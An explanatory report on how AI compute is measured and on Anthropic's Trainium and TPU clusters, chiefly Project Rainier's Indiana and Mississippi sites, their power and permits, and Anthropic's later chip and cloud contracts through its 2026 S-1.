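# Anthropic's AI clusters built on Amazon Trainium and Google TPU chips

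## How AI clusters are built and how their computing power is measured

An AI cluster is a large group of networked computers on which a company trains AI models and runs them for customers. Nearly all the computation happens on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that AI requires. Developers outside Google have trained most leading models on Nvidia's accelerators, called GPUs (graphics processing units). Anthropic is the main exception. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model ran mostly on Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's main Trainium cluster is Project Rainier, and it gets its TPUs under a 2025 deal for up to one million chips.

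Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in San Francisco in 2021, earns its money from the Claude models. It has mostly rented its computing power from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google, which are also shareholders. Some of these contracts may be take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The 2025 TPU deal combines renting and buying, with about 600,000 chips rented and 400,000 bought, according to Patel and colleagues. Renting makes the company hard to study from outside because cloud companies often keep secret which customer uses which building.

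### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes a list of numbers, and the chip multiplies that list by one matrix after another. To do this, it multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. For example, inputs 3 and 5 with weights 2 and 4 give 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a multiplication and its addition count as two. Passing a token through a model therefore takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on that token takes about six.

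TPUs do this work in a systolic array, a grid of small multiplying circuits wired to their neighbours. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, then feeds in the inputs from the side. In the example, the top cell of a column holds the weight 2, receives the input 3 and passes 6 down. The cell below holds the weight 4, receives the input 5, adds the product, 20, to the 6 from above and passes on 26. Other columns compute other results at the same time, and the next token's numbers follow one step behind. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the array needs no memory access during the multiplication. Recent TPUs use grids of 256 by 256 cells, so one grid can do 65,536 multiply-adds per clock cycle. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also bases Trainium2's matrix engines on a systolic array.

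An Nvidia GPU has matrix units too, but many small ones. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison, has 528 of them, four in each of its 132 largely independent processors. Google's TPU v5p has eight large units in two cores. This comparison comes from *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, a book Google DeepMind published in 2025. GPU hardware makes many scheduling decisions while a program runs. On a TPU, the compiler, the software that turns a model into chip instructions, has to plan the movement of data in advance, and software also manages Trainium's on-chip memory. According to the book, which gives Google's view of its own product here, TPUs are cheaper to build and often get closer to their rated speed. The book also says that GPUs more often work on a new task without much tuning.

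### Rated speed and number formats

Peak throughput is the highest number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) listed on a chip's specification sheet. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits (two bytes), and FP8 uses 8 bits (one byte). A chip usually does about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, but with less precision. The H100 reaches 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

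Some chips can skip part of the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern, which is called sparsity. Vendors often advertise the resulting speed, although most training does not use sparsity. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists three ratings for the same chip: 667 teraFLOP/s in BF16, 1,299 in FP8 and 2,563 with sparsity. Using the sparse figure in place of the BF16 one can inflate an estimate almost fourfold. Peak throughput below always means the figure without sparsity.

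To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak throughput. The research group Epoch AI uses FP8 throughput, according to its *Methodology*, because it believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. By this measure, a Trainium2 equals about 0.66 H100s. The unit does not account for memory, which determines the speed of much of the work AI companies do.

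### When arithmetic is the limit and when memory is

A model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. Its capacity determines how large a model a chip can hold, and its bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 terabytes per second from it.

*Hardware*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a small model with one billion weights as an example. The weights take up 2 gigabytes in BF16. To generate one token, the chip has to read all of them once and do about 2 billion FLOP. On an H100, the arithmetic takes 2 microseconds and the reading takes about 600, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Because the work is memory-limited, a chip with twice the peak throughput would generate tokens hardly any faster.

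If the chip processes 300 tokens together, it still reads the weights only once, in the same 600 microseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 600 microseconds as well. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the speed, and peak throughput starts to matter. The crossover is peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth, which is 295 FLOP per byte for the H100 in BF16. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives about 240 for an older TPU, so the two designs have similar crossovers. The crossover doesn't depend on model size, as long as the matrices are large.

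### Joining the chips

No single accelerator can hold a leading model. Just storing the weights of a 200-billion-weight model in BF16 takes 400 gigabytes, which fills the memory of five H100s. Training needs more memory because the chips must also store each weight's gradient (the direction in which to change it) and some running averages. Dive into Deep Learning puts the total at 16 to 18 bytes per weight for a common training method, so the same model needs 40 to 45 H100s.

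Builders connect chips at two levels. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links, which are called NVLink at Nvidia, NeuronLink at Amazon, and ICI (inter-chip interconnect) at Google. A slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. An Nvidia H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, sends data to the other seven chips in its domain at 450, and has about 50 as its share of the scale-out network. Engineers therefore try to split a model so that the heaviest traffic stays inside a domain.

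Nvidia's scale-up domains use switches, which let any chip reach any other directly, and newer ones hold 72 GPUs. Google wires its chips as a torus, a grid in which each chip links only to its neighbours and the ends of every row are joined. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that the number of links per chip stays constant as the grid grows, which keeps the wiring cheap. However, a message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Amazon calls a scale-up domain of Trainium chips an UltraServer, which holds 64 chips with Trainium2 and up to 144 with Trainium3.

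### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Because the text already exists, each chip can process thousands of tokens at once, well past the crossover where computation replaces memory bandwidth as the limit, so pretraining speed depends mostly on peak throughput. Pretraining also puts load on the scale-out network, since copies of the model working on different text have to combine their gradients at every step.

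*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) treats the two phases of serving customers, prefill and decode, almost as separate problems. In prefill, the chip reads all the tokens of the customer's prompt together, and arithmetic is often the limit, much as in training. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the last, and memory bandwidth is the limit. Operators reduce the bandwidth needed per customer by decoding for many customers at once, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. The benefit is limited because each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chip must also read for every token and which grows with the length of the text. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning therefore use up memory capacity as well as bandwidth. Customers also want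 quick answers, which limits how many of them an operator can make wait for a shared batch.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that comes after pretraining, but much of its work on the chip resembles serving. The model writes several attempts at a task, a checker or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements in which writing the attempts took from roughly 70% to more than 90% of each step. In their own smaller test it took 49%, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. In all of these setups, the update waits for the writing to finish, so a few very long attempts can leave many chips idle. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies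 HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on the writing, as in serving.

So a chip with modest peak throughput and good memory bandwidth may be a poor choice for pretraining but a good one for the other two. For the same reason, a month of reinforcement learning probably adds fewer FLOP to a model than a month of pretraining on the same chips.

### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model. No training run sustains its chips' peak throughput, so estimates multiply that peak by model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of it that goes into the model's own arithmetic during the run. MFU falls when chips wait for memory or the network. It also falls when training programs repeat work, as some do by discarding intermediate results to save memory and then computing them again, because MFU doesn't count the repeated computation. When Google compared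 its TPU v4 with published Nvidia results that had counted such repeats, it multiplied those results by 0.75.

The formula, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out in almost the same terms, is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds**

Suppose a company trains on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% MFU, in BF16. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

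Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, and Patel and colleagues use 30% as a rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs. Across the 30–50% range, the example comes to between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^25. If the same run used FP8 throughout and still reached 40% of the higher peak, the total would double from 3.1 to 6.2 × 10^25, so an outsider who knows the chips but not the number format is already uncertain by a factor of two.

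Utilisation is usually a smaller source of error in estimates of training compute than hardware or training time. Epoch AI considers an estimate accurate to within a factor of three either way if only the utilisation is unknown, but typically allows a factor of about 30 if the hardware and training time are guesses. For Anthropic, it is hard to know how many chips worked on one model and for how long.

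MFU also affects the cost of computation. Total cost of ownership (TCO) covers purchase, power, housing and running costs, and analysts usually state it per chip per hour. A chip that costs 30% less per hour than another chip with the same peak throughput saves no money if it reaches 28% MFU and the other reaches 40%.

### Why clusters come in gigawatts

Companies often announce a cluster's size in megawatts or gigawatts of electrical power. Power is hard to get, and in some places it takes longer to arrange than chips. Patel and colleagues called it Google's main bottleneck in deploying TPUs. A site's power supply also outlasts any generation of chips. Outsiders can estimate power more easily than the number of chips, because substations, generators and cooling equipment, unlike chips, show up in permits and satellite images.

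A cluster has several power figures, depending on what is counted. The 10,000 H100s in the example draw at most 7 megawatts, at 700 watts each. Their servers draw 12.75 megawatts, including the chips, ordinary processors, memory and fans. Network switches and other computing equipment bring the total to about 14.5 megawatts, which is called the IT power. To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI assumes that most operators' sites use 1.4 times their IT power. The whole site therefore needs about 20 megawatts, nearly three times what the chips use. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for Amazon and Google, whose data centres waste less power.

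Newer servers use less power for overhead. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the site, for a total of 2.44. At those ratios, one gigawatt of IT power would run about 570,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, while one gigawatt of site power would run only about 410,000. Announcements often don't specify whether a figure is IT power or site power. These figures all describe capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

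## Project Rainier in announcements, permits and satellite images

Project Rainier's main site covers 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon has given several chip counts for the project but has said little about where the chips are, so outsiders use permits, utility filings and satellite images to check its figures.

### From announcement to activation

Amazon was talking to electricity companies about AI sites in early 2023 and owned the New Carlisle land by early 2024, according to Weise and Metz's *At Amazon’s biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI*. Amazon announced the project on 3 December 2024. In the press release *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024), it promised Anthropic a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips.

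Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), a timeline of the site that relies heavily on satellite images, begins with land clearing in February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024. Seven buildings were standing by early June 2025, and Epoch AI treats them as operational from later that month.

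In September 2025, *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described three AWS campuses for Anthropic in the last stages of construction, with over 1.3 gigawatts of IT capacity between them. The authors work at SemiAnalysis, which tracks such sites by satellite. They expected the largest campus to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, but doubted that the three sites were earning AWS much yet, because Trainium had run into problems during assembly.

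In mid-October AWS's chief executive said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. In an article on 29 October, Amazon declared Rainier fully operational with nearly half a million chips and said it expected Claude to be on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. In the summary at the top of the article, Claude is "now on more than 1 million" chips, but in the body the million is still a target, so the summary may have been edited later.

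### Where the project stands in late 2026

In February 2026 Amazon reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" across the company, but it still put Rainier at more than 500,000. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that Rainier's number would keep rising, according to MarketBeat. Amazon's later figures cover the whole company. Amazon said it received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to early 2026, over half of them Trainium. It also announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity. In October 2026 Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate, about 2.25 million chips a year, includes Nvidia chips and covers every Amazon site.

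The best recent figures for New Carlisle come from Epoch AI, which counts 18 operational buildings with 1,037 megawatts of IT power as of 19 October 2026, equivalent to 818,000 H100s. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first among the sites it tracks. Epoch AI has apparently since raised its figure for Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which moves New Carlisle to second place.

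It is less clear whether Rainier has begun to move to Trainium3. Amazon says the newer chip started shipping at the beginning of 2026 and was doing production work by February, but it did not say where. Epoch AI assumes Trainium3 for buildings 19 to 32, which it expects to be running in March 2028. It seems to assume the same for buildings 17 and 18, which it counts from October 2026, because it estimates about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt for both groups, against about 750 for the first sixteen buildings. However, the summary of the site mentions only Trainium2. Trainium3 may already be at New Carlisle, but the evidence is Epoch AI's apparent assumption about buildings 17 and 18.

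### What Amazon's wording leaves open

In October 2025, Jassy described Rainier as a cluster "spanning multiple U.S. data centers" (Amazon, *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). This could mean seven neighbouring buildings in Indiana or sites in several states, because people use "data centre" for both a single building and a whole campus. Weise and Metz call each building at New Carlisle a data centre, whereas Epoch AI applies the term to all of an owner's AI buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other.

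Project Rainier probably has more than one site, because Amazon's activation article calls the Indiana county "one of the Project Rainier sites". *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites an unnamed source who placed the cluster in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown told Weise and Metz that having so much computing power in one spot would make "one big run" possible. Amazon says its network connects UltraServers within and across data centres, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic could train a single model across Indiana and Mississippi at a useful speed.

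Amazon has also used "five times" for different comparisons. In its December 2024 press release, Amazon said Rainier had more than five times the exaflops used to train Anthropic's then-current models and was over five times the size of Anthropic's previous cluster. Gadi Hutt, who works on Amazon's chips, made the cluster comparison in an interview with SiliconANGLE (2024). In October 2025 Amazon again claimed more than five times the compute used for Anthropic's "previous AI models", although Anthropic had released several new models in the meantime.

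These statements most likely compare the rated speed of two clusters. If so, Anthropic's earlier cluster had at most about 66,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Rainier's, since 500,000 Trainium2 chips equal about 330,000 H100s. A model trained on Rainier would get five times as much training compute only if Anthropic used the entire cluster for as long as it used the earlier one, and at the same utilisation.

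Anthropic probably doesn't use the entire cluster for training. Amazon said that Claude's million chips would do "training and inference" (inference means serving) but didn't say how much of each. According to Albergotti, most of the chips do inference, and Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customer demand is higher. Eight weeks earlier, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had written that the three campuses were solely for training. Albergotti's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and was written after the cluster was running, although he gives no source for the split. Both accounts are now over a year old. Training and inference also overlap, since much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference.

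### Is the million one cluster?

Several statements suggest that Rainier itself was meant to have a million chips. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* reported this. PPC Land quoted Jassy as describing "a cluster that has 500,000 plus chips going to 1 million" on the October 2025 earnings call. Ron Diamant, the head architect of Trainium, told Albergotti that Rainier needed roughly a gigawatt and could reach 1,300 exaflops. A million Trainium2 chips reach 1,299 exaFLOP/s at peak FP8 speed, so Diamant must have been describing a cluster of that size.

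In Amazon's written statements, however, Rainier has about half a million chips and Claude runs on a million. The February 2026 report is consistent with this, giving a total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, with "500,000+" of them in Rainier. The other chips running Claude could be in ordinary AWS data centres that serve Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from Anthropic and other developers. Most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium2.

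The interview with AWS's chief executive also supports the second reading. He placed about 500,000 chips in Indiana alone, and two weeks later Amazon gave nearly the same number for all of Rainier, so the official count apparently covered little beyond New Carlisle. The million is more likely a total across Amazon's sites than the size of one connected cluster, and Jassy and Diamant were probably describing where Rainier was heading. Amazon's wording can't settle the matter because it is sometimes imprecise. The activation article describes Rainier as tens of thousands of UltraServers, but at 64 chips each, half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, and a million make fewer than 16,000.

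### The sites, their power supply and their permits

In mid-2025 Amazon planned around 30 buildings at New Carlisle, each larger than a football stadium, with a total demand of 2.2 gigawatts. Its tax agreement had covered only 16. The local utility, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, told regulators that its peak load in Indiana would grow from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 by about 2030. According to Weise and Metz, Amazon's campus accounts for about half of that growth, or at least 2.1 gigawatts. This is useful confirmation of the 2.2-gigawatt figure because the utility has to build for the load.

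The site takes its electricity from the regional grid and has diesel generators for outages. Because the generators pollute the air, Amazon needs air permits for them. These permits are public and usually list the number of generators and the capacity of each. If the generators can power the whole site, as operators often intend, their total capacity is close to the site's peak demand.

For example, Pennsylvania approved 48 generators of 2.75 megawatts and five small ones for an Amazon data centre in Salem Township, according to PA Environment Daily's *DEP Approves Air Quality Permit For Installation Of 53 Emergency Power Generators* (2026). Together they supply about 135 megawatts. Dividing by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.2 for Amazon sites gives about 113 megawatts of IT power. The data centre may be Albergotti's Pennsylvania site, but the permit notice does not connect it to Anthropic.

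Amazon told ABC57's *The Real Story* that it had applied for 911 generators across two campuses in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI infers from a May 2026 permit filing for buildings 19 to 32 that the whole site will eventually need 2.3 gigawatts. If the 911 generators are meant to supply all of that power, they average about 2.5 megawatts each, which is plausible given the size of the Pennsylvania generators.

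Permits describe what a company plans to install, not necessarily what it installs. WVPE (2026) reported in June that Indiana's regulator had found two generators rated at 1,600 kilowatts where it had approved 1,500. That difference is too small to matter for a power estimate, but plans also change in larger ways. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) covers an application for two more generators and changes to existing ones, sixteen months after the original permit. Counting generators also gives too low a figure for some of the largest AI sites, which now have much less backup power than their peak demand.

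Two campuses in Mississippi are probably also part of Rainier. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) lists five operational buildings at Canton with 284 megawatts of IT power, and its *Amazon Ridgeland* (2026) lists four buildings with 228 megawatts. Weise and Metz also named North Carolina as a possible location. Amazon is planning a 21-building campus there, but it was still seeking generator permits in August 2026, according to Rives and Bennett (2026).

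### Estimating power from satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment in a high-resolution image. It then counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into a capacity per unit. The rest is arithmetic:

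**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

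Other estimates are less exact. Given the product specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, but it had used the same cases to adjust its model. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment leads to larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

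This method doesn't work at New Carlisle. Amazon's chips give off less heat than Nvidia's newest ones, so Amazon can cool the buildings by blowing outside air through them, and there are no rows of fans to count. Epoch AI says that standard AWS buildings are outside the scope of its cooling model. For these sites it combines images with permits, the efficiency of the chips and press reports. The result is close to a count of buildings, because its figures for the first sixteen at New Carlisle, the five at Canton and the four at Ridgeland all work out at about 57 megawatts each. That is reasonable if the buildings are alike, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that AWS still uses a five-year-old design. But any error in the 57-megawatt figure would apply to every building, so the errors wouldn't cancel out when the sites are added up. If the figure is off by a factor of 1.4 either way,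 New Carlisle's current IT power could be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

Start dates are also estimates. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an AWS building begins operating five months after its roof is complete. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that New Carlisle would pass one gigawatt of total site power in January 2026. Epoch AI later put the date in late March.

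Epoch AI judged from satellite images that four buildings at Ridgeland were operational in mid-May 2026, because the shells, generators and most of the landscaping looked finished. A few weeks later, *Where do Amazon's data centers in Mississippi stand?* (Rozier, 2026) reported, based on information from Amazon, that Canton was operating and Ridgeland was still under development. Amazon's count of five operational buildings at Canton matched Epoch AI's. Amazon is in a better position to know Ridgeland's status, and a building can look complete for months while it waits for chips, so Ridgeland's 228 megawatts probably came online later than Epoch AI estimated, if they have come online at all.

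### Comparing the chip counts with the power

Epoch AI estimates the first seven buildings at 398 megawatts and 300,000 H100-equivalents. That corresponds to about 457,000 Trainium2 chips, each using about 870 watts including its share of the servers and network. Amazon's figure for the same buildings was nearly 500,000 chips, within about 10% of that estimate. The table applies the same 870 watts per chip to Epoch AI's later figures for New Carlisle.

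| Date | Buildings counted as operational | IT power | Trainium2 chips that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 457,000 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 720,000 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 1.05 million |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 1.05 million, plus two buildings probably modelled with Trainium3 |

Amazon expected Claude to be running on a million chips by the end of 2025, when New Carlisle had room for about 720,000. Amazon's own count of 500,000 chips in seven buildings would raise that estimate only to about 790,000. Adding Canton's 284 megawatts to New Carlisle's capacity gives 910 megawatts, enough for about 1.05 million chips. Amazon's figure is therefore physically plausible, but only if it includes sites in at least two states. By spring 2026, New Carlisle alone could have held a million chips, which would also fit the SemiAnalysis forecast for the largest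 campus.

The October 2025 reports of a million chips already in use are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle and Canton, which allow for about 780,000 at that point. Chips elsewhere in AWS or error in the estimate could account for the difference. Diamant's gigawatt figure, however, is consistent with his exaflops figure, because a million chips at 870 watts each, multiplied by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, need about 1.04 gigawatts.

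All of these comparisons assume that the buildings are filled with Trainium2, but buildings filled with Trainium3 would look the same in satellite images. Epoch AI counts buildings 12 to 16 as operational from March 2026, after Trainium3 had begun shipping, but assumes they use Trainium2. With Trainium3, those buildings would have about 295,000 H100-equivalents of computing power rather than 215,000, for the same electricity.

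Outsiders also can't easily tell who is using the chips. Jassy called Rainier "specific for Anthropic", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of New Carlisle without qualification, but marks it as "speculative" for Canton and Ridgeland. Those two campuses have about 510 megawatts, a third of the 1,550 megawatts that Epoch AI attributes to the three sites.

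## The Google TPU deal and Anthropic's later contracts

Google is Anthropic's other large source of non-Nvidia chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google Cloud to include up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth "tens of billions of dollars". It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Google Cloud's chief executive mentioned Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, in the announcement, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the chips would be Ironwoods. A gigawatt for a million chips is 1,000 watts per chip, somewhat more than the 870 watts for a Trainium2.

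Over the following year Anthropic signed contracts worth many times as much, and a large part of the money goes to GPUs.

### Bought and rented TPUs

The 400,000 chips that Anthropic is buying are Ironwoods, according to Patel and colleagues. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and arranges their manufacture, sells Anthropic these chips in finished racks for about $10 billion. Fluidstack, a cloud company, houses and operates them. Anthropic is renting another 600,000 TPUs from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion.

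The TPUs Anthropic bought are easier to locate than the ones it rents. The bought chips go in Fluidstack's buildings, which belong to smaller companies that report large leases to their investors, so outsiders can often find them. Google can put the rented chips anywhere in its own data centres, next to TPUs that serve Google's products, and no permit or satellite image would show which ones Anthropic uses.

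Outside analysts estimated the split, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned only Google. However, when Anthropic (2026) announced a further TPU agreement in April 2026, it described its relationship with Broadcom as an existing one, which fits the analysts' account.

### Borrowing to buy the chips

Anthropic has apparently left much of the TPU buying to others. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were seeking lenders for a debt deal of about $36 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The money goes to a special-purpose vehicle, a company created only for this transaction, which buys TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and repays the lenders from the rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced about $35 billion of this debt through four other companies' filings, so the deal evidently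 closed.

If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would be left with used TPUs, which probably have few buyers. Broadcom therefore supports the senior debt, the part that the vehicle has to repay first. Augment calls this residual-value support, which normally means that the guarantor makes up the difference if the equipment is worth less than an agreed amount. Broadcom should have to pay nothing as long as Anthropic pays its rent. Cape Fear Advisors put the guaranteed part at $29 billion, so more than four-fifths of the lending depends on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

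The debt is also three and a half times the $10 billion that Patel and colleagues estimated for the 400,000 Ironwoods, so it must pay for later orders or other equipment too. Forkast reported a preliminary plan for another $36 billion arranged the same way.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement, effective 31 March 2026, under which an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Instead of cash, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of these fees in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% grows to about $1.09 billion after a year. The arrangement lets Anthropic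 use chips well before it pays for them. The companies redacted the price per pod (a large group of linked TPUs) from the public version, so outsiders can't work out how many chips the $42 billion covers.

### Contracts since November 2025

Anthropic's next large deal was with Microsoft and Nvidia. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists planned investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia, and a commitment by Anthropic to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, an amount InterCapital puts at about 3.5 gigawatts. The same month it signed with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts.

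In May, Anthropic signed its first computing agreements with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites. They were worth nearly $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The two companies had expanded them several times by October. In July, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It later signed contracts with Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out Nvidia GPUs.

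Anthropic made the binding terms public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The table's dollar figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX come from the S-1 and its first amendment, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

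| Date | Supplier | Chips | Gigawatts | Dollars | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | up to 1 | at least $44.9 billion (first announced as $30 billion) | Nov 2026 |
| Mar 2026, amended to Oct | Google Cloud | mainly TPUs | unclear | at least $121.3 billion | Apr 2026 |
| Apr 2026 | Google, Broadcom | next-generation TPUs | about 3.5 | over $160 billion for Broadcom's TPUs, in a draft of the S-1 | 2027 |
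| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Trainium | up to 5 | at least $110.0 billion over ten years | May 2026 |
| May–Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | unclear | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 |
| Jul 2026 | AMD | MI450 GPUs | up to 2 | unclear | 2027 at the earliest |
| Aug 2026 | Nscale | probably Nvidia GPUs | unclear | $45 billion | unclear |
| By Sep 2026 | Lambda | probably Nvidia GPUs | unclear | up to about $41 billion | unclear |
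| By Oct 2026 | Google and others | TPUs | unclear | $125–150 billion | 2028–2031 |

The Google Cloud contract may well include the 600,000 rented TPUs from 2025, so some of the spending may not be new. Anthropic also has many smaller suppliers. Akamai, for example, will receive about $11.6 billion over seven years, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Some contracts cover buildings and power but no chips. In this part of its plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases what it needs in data centres that partners provide and manage. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. TeraWulf's lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028, runs for twenty years. Anthropic secures such sites early and commits to chips only when its needs are clearer, so it has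 not yet chosen a chip maker for part of its future capacity.

### The return to GPUs

In its October 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed three kinds of chip: TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Its S-1 also lists AMD GPUs. How much the mix has changed depends on whether one measures contracted gigawatts, contracted dollars or current spending.

Measured in gigawatts, Anthropic still relies mainly on Google and Amazon. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) relays a September count of 14.8 gigawatts in deals since October 2025, of which Google and Amazon provide 11. Other suppliers provide the remaining 3.8 gigawatts, or 26%. The GPU share could be lower, because some of these suppliers may house TPUs.

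GPUs look more important when measured in dollars. The contracts with Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda total about $251 billion, and those with Google Cloud, Amazon and Broadcom total about $391 billion, excluding the TPUs for 2028 to 2031. GPUs make up 39% of the combined total, not counting AMD. But nearly half of the GPU money is in the $120.5 billion SpaceX contract, which Anthropic can largely avoid spending. Without SpaceX, the GPU share falls to 25%.

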